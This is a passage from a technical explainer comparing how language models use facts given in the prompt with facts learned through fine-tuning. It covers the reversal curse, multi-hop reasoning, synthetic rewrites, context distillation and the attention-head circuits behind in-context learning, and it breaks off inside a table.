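Researchers call it "out-of-context reasoning" when a model uses facts from its training that are absent from the prompt. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and other colleagues trained models on separate documents stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent AI's model, the models sometimes answered in German. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a chain of associations, from the company to Pangolin to German, could be enough to produce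 this result. They add that accuracy in such experiments is usually low.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes more striking cases. Models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state that the code they write is insecure. A model fine-tuned to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century. But every training example in these cases supported the same conclusion, so they show that models can learn a general tendency from many examples, which is different from using a single fact in a new way.

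A model can also recognise a reversed fact that it cannot produce. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open models on celebrity facts with the name first. The models scored between 0.3% and 3.9% when asked for the name that matched a description, but 65% to 78% when given four names to choose from, against 25% for guessing. When the facts had the description first, the models could usually give the name if asked directly, but did little better than guessing when choosing from a list. Lin and colleagues found that the models tend to start from a name and recall what they know about it, which fails if they have only learned to get from the description to the name.

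The transformer design doesn't make the reversal curse unavoidable either. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained ordinary transformers on facts that used a single symbol for each person or thing, instead of a name made of several tokens. These models learned to reverse new facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the correct answer always ranks first. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter language model from near zero to 50% on reversals by changing the fine-tuning data.

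### Comparisons that favour fine-tuning

Some studies have found that fine-tuning generalises at least as well as in-context learning. Mosbach and colleagues found this in 2023 using MNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got the same result on MNLI but doubt that the dataset is a good test, partly because models may have seen it in pretraining.

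They think unequal conditions explain much of the disagreement between studies. Some studies that favoured fine-tuning gave it more examples or compared models of different sizes. Some that favoured context ran fine-tuning for only one or a few passes through the data.

Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting by inventing grammars that generate strings of symbols and giving the same strings to 18 open models each way. They then tested how well a model's probabilities distinguished new grammatical strings from strings with one error, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on enough strings, for example 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the averages for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Most models also did worse with strings in the prompt than after fine-tuning on the same number. When the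 researchers changed some rules of the grammar before testing, the two methods performed about equally, and neither worked well except on the grammar closest to the original.

These results are compatible with the reversal curse. As when GPT-2 learned Shakespeare's style, the model is tested on producing more of what its training data contained, whereas the memo contains a single fact and the question requires the model to reverse it.

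Lampinen and colleagues also tested an invented procedure for transforming mathematical formulas, which is closer to a skill than to a fact. With few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more examples to the prompt made little difference, while fine-tuning improved steadily as the number grew.

*Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models*, a study of medium-sized models, offers a possible reason for the difference. It found that fine-tuning suppresses input features irrelevant to the training task, while in-context learning preserves them. Suppressing these features would do no harm if the test is the same task, but it could remove information needed to answer a different question.

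### Newer models

The reversal curse still affects recent models after ordinary fine-tuning. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and found reversal accuracy near 0%. A different training method raised accuracy to 45% on the celebrity data, but only if the training sometimes required the model to predict the name from the description.

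Companies don't publish the training data of the largest models, so *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested these models indirectly, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It first checked whether a model could supply each fact when given the article up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do this for 95–98% of the facts. It then asked about each fact in both directions and in different wordings. When they answered without reasoning first, the same models failed this stricter test on 25–33% of the facts. Questions that reversed the article's order were harder than direct ones, except in multiple choice. This agrees with the results on smaller models.

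Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not reliably recall, and it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions. This is probably because a model can list possible names and check what it knows about each, which turns a reverse question into several direct ones. OpenAI and Google have since replaced these models, and most current ones can reason in this way, so users will see fewer reversal failures than tests without reasoning suggest.

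A similar gap appears on questions that require combining two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could not combine two of these facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned before fine-tuning.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, with reasoning turned off, on questions that require combining facts, either recalled from memory or given in the prompt. A typical question was "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", which requires the model to identify the director and then recall his birth year. The test included only questions for which the model knew every separate fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 37–64% of the two-step questions correctly from memory. When the prompt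 contained the facts, with invented names and among 16 irrelevant chains of facts, these three models answered every two-step question correctly.

The strongest models have become better at combining facts from memory. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without written reasoning, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The questions used facts the models had learned in pretraining, so the results don't show that a model could do the same with a fact from a single fine-tuning document.

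### When to expect a large gap

The refund memo meets most of the conditions for a large gap. It states a specific fact, always in the same order, and nothing else in the data points to the answer. If the company also trained the model on fifty emails about large refunds that all ended with Novak's approval, fine-tuning would probably work much better.

A model's ability to draw inferences from a fact also depends on whether training combined that fact with others. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models that recalled 97% of single facts about people but failed to combine them. Adding examples of combined facts to pretraining helped with new questions about the people in those examples, but never with questions about anyone else. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*,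 similarly found that a standard transformer answered almost no two-step questions correctly if the connecting person or thing had never appeared in a two-step training example. Training data probably includes many such examples for a famous person but may include none for a newly appointed refunds manager.

The gap can narrow depending on how the model has to answer. A fine-tuned chatbot would be more likely to name Novak if it could reason first, or if the prompt listed the company's four managers.

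A large gap also requires that the model can make the inference from text in its prompt, and small models often cannot. On some of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models of up to eight billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, received three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. Even the best model found the year asked for only about half the time, when guessing would be right a third of the time.

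Larger models reach their limit with longer chains. In Detkov and colleagues' tests, Kimi's accuracy with the facts in the prompt fell from 99% for three steps to 29% for six. From memory, all three models scored 12% or lower at four steps, so the gap between prompt and memory was large for chains of moderate length and shrank for the longest ones. The models did best on six-step questions, scoring 36–71%, when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, which let the models use their trained knowledge as well.

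## Why trained facts can be hard to reach, and how context is moved into weights

If a chatbot fine-tuned on the refund memo can't say who signs for a £620 refund, training may have changed its weights too little to store the fact. Or the weights may store the fact, but the question doesn't prompt the model to recall it. Training on the memo more times can fix the first problem but may not help with the second.

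### How many exposures a fact needs

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how a single exposure to a passage changes a model. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model with published intermediate versions, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. After each training step they measured the log-probability of the correct ending to sentences about these subjects. Each passage raised this log-probability within a few steps. The rise was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for rewordings and smallest for sentences that combined several facts.

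The gain then faded as the model trained on other text. If *R*(*t*) is the fraction of the gain that remains after *t* steps, the results fit:

*R*(*t*₂) − *R*(*t*₁) ≈ −*a* · log(*t*₂ / *t*₁)

The model therefore loses about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The constant *a*, which sets the speed of forgetting, was generally higher when the model saw ten identical copies of a passage than when it saw ten rewordings. The copies produced larger immediate gains, but by step 2,000 the two methods had reached a similar level.

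A fact therefore has to appear again before the gain from its last appearance is gone. Chang and colleagues infer that if the interval is too long, no amount of training will teach the model the fact. They extrapolated this threshold from fitted curves rather than observing it directly. A model with seven billion parameters gained more from each passage than one with a billion, but additional pretraining did not make a model learn faster.

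Models can learn to recite a text after very few exposures. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) found that one exposure was generally enough for a model to distinguish a text it had trained on from a new one. After three exposures, most models could complete a text almost perfectly from part of it, and they could still recall some texts after 100,000 further updates.

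Facts scattered through a large training set need more exposures. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small transformers on web text mixed with biographies of 20,000 invented people, who each appeared between 1 and 256 times. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 appearances. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters improved quickly over the first 300 exposures to an invented fact and levelled off at around 1,000. All these models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones probably need fewer exposures.

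A model's average loss can hide poor learning of rare facts, because frequent text dominates the average. When Lu and Zhang trained with 4-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, the loss on ordinary web text rose by only about 2%, but the models needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall.

### Rare facts in large models

In real training data too, frequency strongly predicts whether a model can recall a fact, as *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports. But the largest models now store most rare facts, at least those on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth:

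| Gemini 3 Pro | Rarely visited pages | Popular pages |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied the fact when given the article up to that point | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Of those facts, answered questions without reasoning first | 63.3% | 84.6% |

The difference in storage is 5 percentage points, while the difference in access is 21. Storage is a bigger problem for small models. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts tested, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Wikipedia is also a favourable case, because developers are likely to give it priority in training, unlike a company memo that exists in one copy.

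Retrieval is the usual remedy for rare facts, but search systems can have trouble with rare subjects too. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes earlier tests in which searches by meaning did much worse than keyword search on simple questions about particular people and things. Keyword search doesn't always help much either. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral 7B on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects. Giving the model five Wikipedia passages found by keyword raised its accuracy only from 22.01% to 22.65%.

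### Facts that a model has learned but cannot retrieve

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated storing a fact from accessing it by training two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages, using made-up countries and capitals.

1. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions, commands and labels such as "Capital of A: B."
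2. In the second stage, both copies trained on the same 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.
3. The researchers then asked for the new facts in several ways, which they call request forms. Apart from the original statement, none of the forms in the test had appeared in either stage.

| Request form | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
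| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had learned the new facts equally well, as their scores on the original statement show. But the copy that had seen only statements could not produce any of the capitals when the request looked like an item in a list. Its score on these requests stayed at zero even after training on the new facts for four times as long.

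The other copy did not need true or related facts to gain its skill in the first stage. First-stage training on mismatched capitals raised accuracy on the list form to 63.9%, and training on currencies raised it to 90.0%. In a separate test, showing 5% of the new facts in the five forms raised list-form accuracy on the remaining facts to 38.1%, compared with 0.3% when the same 5% were reworded as other statements.

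The words just before the answer mattered most. When the list request ended in "is" instead of a colon, the copy trained only on statements answered correctly 94.8% of the time. The researchers therefore examined the hidden state immediately before the answer, which they call the context state. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a transformer layer computes for one position in the text.

Inserting the context state from a successful statement request into the network while it processed the list request raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. States taken from requests about a different country or about a currency worked almost as well as one from a request about the same country. The context state was therefore making an answer already in the weights accessible, rather than supplying the answer itself.

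In the last experiment, while the model learned each new fact, the researchers usually shifted its context state towards the one that another request form produces. They removed the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, although they had not used that form to calculate the shift. A random shift of the same size raised it to only 10.0%. The training text was the same as before in every case, so the difference came from the model's internal state while it learned.

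In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a two-layer transformer trained on artificial data. The model learned facts from sentence-like sequences but scored near zero when the prompt listed pairs, such as a landmark and its country, and left the last pair incomplete. Fine-tuning it on such lists for half of the subjects also made the facts about the other half accessible.

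These failures are probably less severe in large chatbots, which have been trained on many kinds of request. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most capable small model that Jang and colleagues tested, scored 60.3% on the list form after training only on statements. Across 13 models, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording and natural rephrasings. The order of the facts still mattered, as it does in the reversal curse.

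A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a fact is missing from the weights. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests whether the fact is there by giving the model the first token of the correct answer and seeing whether it can complete the rest. The paper compares the result with completions from equally plausible wrong first tokens, to check that the model isn't just completing whatever it receives.

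### Adding inferences to the training data

A model that can draw an inference from a document in its prompt can write that inference down, and a developer can then train on it. Lampinen and colleagues did this as follows:

1. Give a language model each sentence separately and ask for rewordings and reversals. From "trillips are taller than zax", it can write "zax are shorter than trillips".
2. Put the whole dataset in the model's context, followed by one of its documents, and ask what follows from that document in combination with the others. Repeat this for every document.
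3. Add the results to the original data. For some datasets, split longer documents into single sentences so that each becomes a separate training example.
4. Fine-tune on everything.

Accuracy on the reversed celebrity facts rose from near zero to almost the level the model reached with the dataset in its prompt. On the nonsense hierarchy of animals and objects, the augmented training often beat putting the data in the prompt. Questions about categories with only one known fact remained hard.

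The added text contains no new information about the world, since it all follows from the original data. Generating it takes extra computation. In step 2 the model reads the whole collection once for every document, so doubling the collection roughly quadruples the reading. Any mistakes the model makes in the added text also become training data.

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the objection that the developer has simply trained the model on the answers to the test. The researchers taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models trained repeatedly on the same statement in two formats, while others trained on 24 varied examples of the fact. The researchers then asked the models new questions, including whether a Zorvathine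 container could hold liquid nitrogen.

Models trained on the repeated statement often recited the fact without answering the question, so their scores were 26 to 28 percentage points lower when the grader required a correct answer than when stating the fact was enough. With varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points, and it was still only 5.4 points when the 24 examples reworded the fact or asked for it directly, with no worked applications. Training longer on the original statement did not consistently improve scores on the harder questions.

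### Training on many synthetic rewrites

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, applied a similar idea to a collection of 265 articles and short books. Simply rewording the documents soon stopped helping, because each new version described the same relationships. Their method, EntiGraph, makes the rewrites cover different ones:

1. A language model reads a document and lists the important people, places, things and ideas in it.
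2. For pairs and groups of three from this list, the model writes a new text about how they are related, with the source document in its prompt to keep it accurate.
3. The developer continues pretraining on all the new texts.

GPT-4 Turbo generated 455 million tokens of text from 1.3 million tokens of source documents. Training Llama 3 8B on the generated text raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, answered without the documents in its prompt, from 39.5% to 56.2%. This gain was 80% as large as the gain from having the documents available.

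A few rewrites are not enough. *SPA* (2026) reports that five rewrites per passage gave only 58.2% accuracy on a set of Wikipedia questions, and its experiments went up to 3,200 per passage. But in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four existing methods with up to 700 million synthetic tokens, and all four levelled off below the accuracy of retrieval.

Training on a mix of synthetic documents and synthetic questions with explained answers overcame this limit. An eight-billion-parameter model reached 67.0% accuracy on the same collection, a relative improvement of 2.6% over retrieval. Writing each document to help answer a particular question increased the improvement to 4.4%. Models trained this way beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and dataset.

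The questions seem to teach models how to recall facts, as the request forms did in Jang and colleagues' experiment. Mixing in questions about unrelated medical records worked better than training only on documents from the target collection. Questions about the target collection worked even better because they also contained relevant facts.

The main test favoured the trained weights because it listed the possible answers and let the model write a short explanation before choosing, both of which make stored facts easier to reach. The method also needs a large amount of synthetic text to match retrieval. The researchers estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model needs 102 times as many synthetic tokens as there are in the source documents, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times as many. At those rates, a company with 10 million tokens of documents would have to generate and train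 on about 1 to 8 billion tokens.

### Training a model to match itself with the context

Context distillation transfers the effect of a prompt into the weights without requiring a developer to write the correct answers. It uses the model with the document in its context as a teacher, and the same model without the document as a student:

1. Choose a prompt *x* to which the document *D* is relevant.
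2. Run the teacher on *D* and *x*, and record its probabilities for every possible next token throughout an answer *y*.
3. Run the student on *x* and the same answer, without *D*.
4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and repeat with other prompts.

The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, added up over the tokens of the answer:

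Σₜ KL[ *p*_teacher(· | *D*, *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ *p*_student(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ]

Ordinary fine-tuning gives the model one correct token at each position, while distillation also gives it the probabilities of the alternatives. The teacher would read the refund memo and the question about £620, and the student would learn to give the same answer from the question alone.

O'Neill and colleagues compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning by teaching a four-billion-parameter model twenty facts, one after another. They then tested it on the first nineteen:

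| Training used for every fact | Correct answers about the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on answers written by the teacher | 13% |
| Distillation on answers written by the student | 27–31% |
| 24 varied examples, ordinary fine-tuning | 46% |

Distillation worked better than repetition, particularly when the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied the probabilities for them. But distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples, even though it used the prompts from those examples. The original model scored 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt, though its answers were graded more leniently.

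How well the model retained a fact depended on how it was trained on later facts. After training on ten more facts, it correctly answered 44–48% of questions about the original fact if the later training used varied examples, and 8–9% if it used repeated statements. The type of training used for the original fact made no clear difference.

Some of the apparent forgetting was again a problem of access. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. But learning the fact had raised the log-probability of the original statement, and typically 69% of that increase remained.

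### Turning retrieved knowledge into weights

*From Lookups to Lessons* applies distillation to passages from a search system. The method, ResMem, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a separate network, called a memory, to correct its predictions:

1. For each section of text in a large collection, a keyword search finds related passages.
2. The original model reads these passages followed by the section. At each position, the software saves the 64 most probable next tokens and their probabilities.
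3. The original model reads the section again without the passages. The memory takes one of the model's hidden states at each position and calculates a correction to the score of every possible next token.
4. Training adjusts the memory so that the corrected predictions match the saved ones and also favour the token that actually comes next.
5. When a user asks a question, the system adds a scaled version of the correction to the model's scores. It doesn't search for anything.

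Because training uses the combined prediction, the memory has little to learn where the original model is already right. Han, He and colleagues trained a memory with 1.54 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and tested it with Mistral 7B on 38,627 questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer:

| Questions | Original model | With keyword retrieval | With ResMem |
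|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, average of three datasets | 29.97% | 24.54% | 30.61% |
| Obscure subjects (PopQA) | 22.01% | 22.65% | 22.85% |
| Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 17.64% | 18.51% | 19.03% |

The average F1 score, which gives credit for partly matching answers, rose from 32.83% to 34.48% across the five datasets. With a single setting for all datasets, the memory corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 correct ones wrong. It used about 2.9 GiB of extra computer memory and made responses 8.6% slower in batches of 16, or 16.3% slower one at a time.

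These gains are small, perhaps partly because Mistral 7B had already learned much of Wikipedia in pretraining. Beating keyword retrieval is weak evidence for the method, since the retrieved passages made the model worse on general knowledge. The method's largest storage reduction, from 602 to 32 GiB on a small part of Wikipedia, is relative to an earlier way of training such memories. Retrieval needs less storage, since a keyword index for all of English Wikipedia takes only 16.7 GB.

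### Why the gap is not a fixed limit of weights

These methods work only because weights can hold facts in a flexible form. Adding inferences to the training data nearly eliminated the reversal failure on the celebrity dataset, and Jang and colleagues made a previously blocked form of request work without changing the training text. The gap between reading a document and training on it therefore comes largely from ordinary training on raw documents, which usually state each fact once or a few times, in one order, and rarely in the form of a later question.

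To close the gap, the developer has to do work in advance, for many possible questions, that a model reading the document in context does only when someone asks. Some of the improvement may come from the model that writes the synthetic text, which is often stronger than the one being trained. In Han, Kim and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the best training data for the 8-billion-parameter one.

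Even after such training, context can still help. On average, models trained on the synthetic data and given retrieved passages scored 9.1% higher in relative terms than the original models with retrieval.

### What is better left in context

Facts that change are easier to keep in a document, where a correction takes one edit. Synthetic rewrites make retraining more work, because the company would have to replace hundreds of texts that name Novak. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes retrieval as particularly effective for rare facts that emerge after a model's training cutoff.

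Private records are another case. A search system can check whether an employee may see a file before putting it in the prompt, and the company can delete the file later. Weights offer no comparable control, because all users of the model share them. The traces that O'Neill and colleagues found also suggest that overwriting a fact does not reliably remove it.

Context is also better for uses that nobody can foresee. A developer can add reversals, likely questions and obvious consequences to the training data, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. If a document mentions 30 people and things, a language model could write about 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. There are over a billion possible groups of all sizes, so Yang and colleagues stopped at three. When the document is in the prompt, the model only has to make the connection that the question requires.

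## How a network turns examples in the prompt into an answer

When a document is in the prompt, the model connects it to the question while producing the answer, and its weights stay the same throughout. Researchers have traced this process in most detail for worked examples with arbitrary labels. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used prompts of up to twelve labelled sentences, like these invented ones:

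- Our train left an hour late → bar
- The staff were kind and helpful → foo
- (more labelled sentences)
- This phone broke after two days →

The correct continuation is "bar". Pretraining does not connect "bar" with complaints, so the model has to get this connection from the prompt.

In each layer of a transformer, attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Information only moves forward, so the hidden state at a word never contains anything about later words. To find out what a head does, researchers change its output and measure the effect on the answer.

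### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains this with the sequence A B C A B, which should continue with C:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The hidden state at C now records that B came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second B looks for a position that came after a B. It finds C and makes C more probable as the next token.

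In 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning. In small models, these heads appeared during training just as the models became better at using earlier text, and removing the heads weakened this ability.

An induction head that matches exact tokens cannot solve the "foo" and "bar" prompt, because the current token is an arrow and the earlier arrows are followed by "foo" as often as by "bar". The head would have to match the kind of sentence instead.

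### Function vector heads

In 2023 two research groups, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues, found another mechanism. Certain heads produce a summary of the task, called a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, locate these heads with Todd and colleagues' method:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and average each head's output.
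2. Shuffle the labels in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) notes that inserting the vector for opposites can make a model give opposites even when its prompt contains no examples of them. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a vector from a single prompt, instead of averaging over prompts, to study what each example contributes.

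Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But function vector heads tended to have high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile, and the reverse was true too. An experiment that removes the strongest induction heads can therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors.

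To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and vice versa. Ablating a head meant replacing its output with its average output over many prompts. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little harm as ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

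This differs from Olsson and colleagues' finding because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between the two measures in three other models. Learning a task from examples and predicting ordinary text better as it gets longer therefore depend on partly different heads.

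In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the network learn the more complex function vector mechanism. They did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

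### A circuit for labelled sentences

Ablation shows which heads matter but not how they work together. Gao and Gao traced the whole sequence in three models that had only pretraining: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen, which has 36 layers of 32 heads, it works like this:

1. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect labels that have already appeared in the prompt.
2. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, such as complaint or compliment, to the label after it. The label's position now works as a memory slot. Its key is the class of the sentence, and its value is the label.
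3. At the final arrow, two heads record the class of the new sentence.
4. Other heads collect the signals about repeated labels at the final arrow. The combined signal, called the gate, allows the next step to happen.
5. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the key of each slot, and copy the labels from the slots that match.
6. About two dozen heads, called brakes, make the most recent label less probable.
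7. The last layers turn what the readers have collected into probabilities for the next token.

Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match a class instead of an exact token, which solves the problem of the identical arrows.

The gate is needed because the attention weights of a head always add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even when there is nothing useful to copy. The readers put their spare attention on the first position in the prompt, known as the attention sink. If *n* of the *N* slots match the new sentence, the share of a reader's attention that goes to them is:

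*n*·e^*L* / [ *n*·e^*L* + (*N* − *n*) + *r* + e^*S* ]

*L* is the match score of a matching slot, *S* is the score of the sink, the other slots score zero, and *r* covers all remaining positions. Suppose two of four slots match, *L* is 2, *S* is 4 and *r* is negligible. The matching slots then get 21% of the attention. If the gate lowers *S* by 3.25, they get 78%. This change is realistic, because in three readers that Gao and Gao measured, the gate lowered the sink's score relative to the matching slots by between 1.75 and 3.65.

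With constants fitted on prompts of twelve examples, the formula also predicted the readers' attention fairly well when each class had only one slot. It failed for prompts of eighteen examples. Each head gave a nearly fixed total amount of attention to matching slots, so adding examples mostly split that total among more slots.

The gate makes the circuit depend on repetition. With one example per class, the model gave the right label about 20% of the time, compared with 60–80% for two examples and 96% for six. Gao and Gao also trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task. These developed a gate only when copying a label from a prompt without repeated labels gave the wrong answer in training. Pretraining may have a similar effect, since most text contains no labelled examples and copying a label after every arrow would usually be wrong.

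The reader heads attend more to later examples, which biases the model towards whichever label came last. The brake heads correct for this bias. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* likewise found, in three Pythia models, that some heads sensitive to the examples' labels work against the correct answer.

### Swapping labels and sentences

The evidence for keys and values comes from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Gao and Gao ran a model on one prompt while replacing some of its internal values with those from the other prompt, then measured how much of the difference in the answer carried over. They used the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in natural-logarithm units (nats). At a margin of 2 nats, the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

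The table shows the results for Qwen, with replacements at the label positions in the eight readers that distinguished the classes most sharply. The prompts contain twelve examples in the first row and six in the second, so the rows' totals are not directly comparable.

| Change to the prompt | Total change in margin | Replacing only the values | Replacing only the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange "foo" and "bar" everywhere | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
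| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

Swapping the labels affects the answer through the values, and changing a sentence's class affects it through the keys. As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. This changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the slot's effect on the answer comes from the class rather than the particular sentence.

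The values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 alone accounted for 86% of the −7.18 effect. Replacing both keys and values at those positions in every layer reproduced the whole effect, but we learn nothing about the model from this. The prompts differ only in their labels, so the same would happen in a transformer with random weights.

Gao and Gao also removed groups of heads, testing the effect on prompts they had not used to choose those heads. Removing 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The most important single reader accounted for only 0.09 nats. Each head can add only a little to the final answer, so the model needs many of them.

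In a stricter test, the researchers kept the heads they had identified and replaced the output of all the others at the final arrow. A first set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. A larger set of 189 did better than the complete model, because many of the heads it left out had been reducing the margin. This test supports the account of how the model reads the slots, but it doesn't test how the model fills them, since the earlier positions ran as normal.

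The three models use the same overall procedure but differ in the details. Llama has a weaker gate. When no label in the prompt repeated, Llama still answered with a label 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen. In Qwen, the sixteen heads that detect repeats account for only about half of the gate signal, and the source of the rest is unknown.

Gao and Gao's account covers only tasks with two classes, short sentences, single-token labels and at most twelve examples. Their main experiments used models with three to four billion parameters. They found the same parts in Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the circuit still worked in a version of Qwen trained to follow instructions. They did not study long answers or prompts that consist of instructions.

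The model failed on some patterns, such as a rule based on the third letter of a word, however many examples the prompt contained. It had no readily usable representation of these features, so there was no class information for the writers to put in the slots. When Gao and Gao wrote the class into the slots directly, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. In this setting, examples attach labels to distinctions the model can already make, but they don't teach it new ones.

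### Flipped labels

If the labels are meaningful words, the model can also answer from what it learned in training. For example, it can label a sentence about a dog "animal" rather than "food" without using the examples. Swapping the two labels in every example makes the examples conflict with the words' meanings. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that large models follow labels flipped in this way, while small models mostly keep to the meanings.

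Gao and Gao separated the two influences by giving models each prompt with normal and with flipped labels. If *R* is the part of the margin that follows the examples and *P* is the part that follows the words' meanings, then:

margin with normal labels = *R* + *P*

margin with flipped labels = *R* − *P*

The table gives the results in nats for four sizes of Qwen3. A positive flipped-label margin means that the model followed the examples.

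| | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* (examples) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
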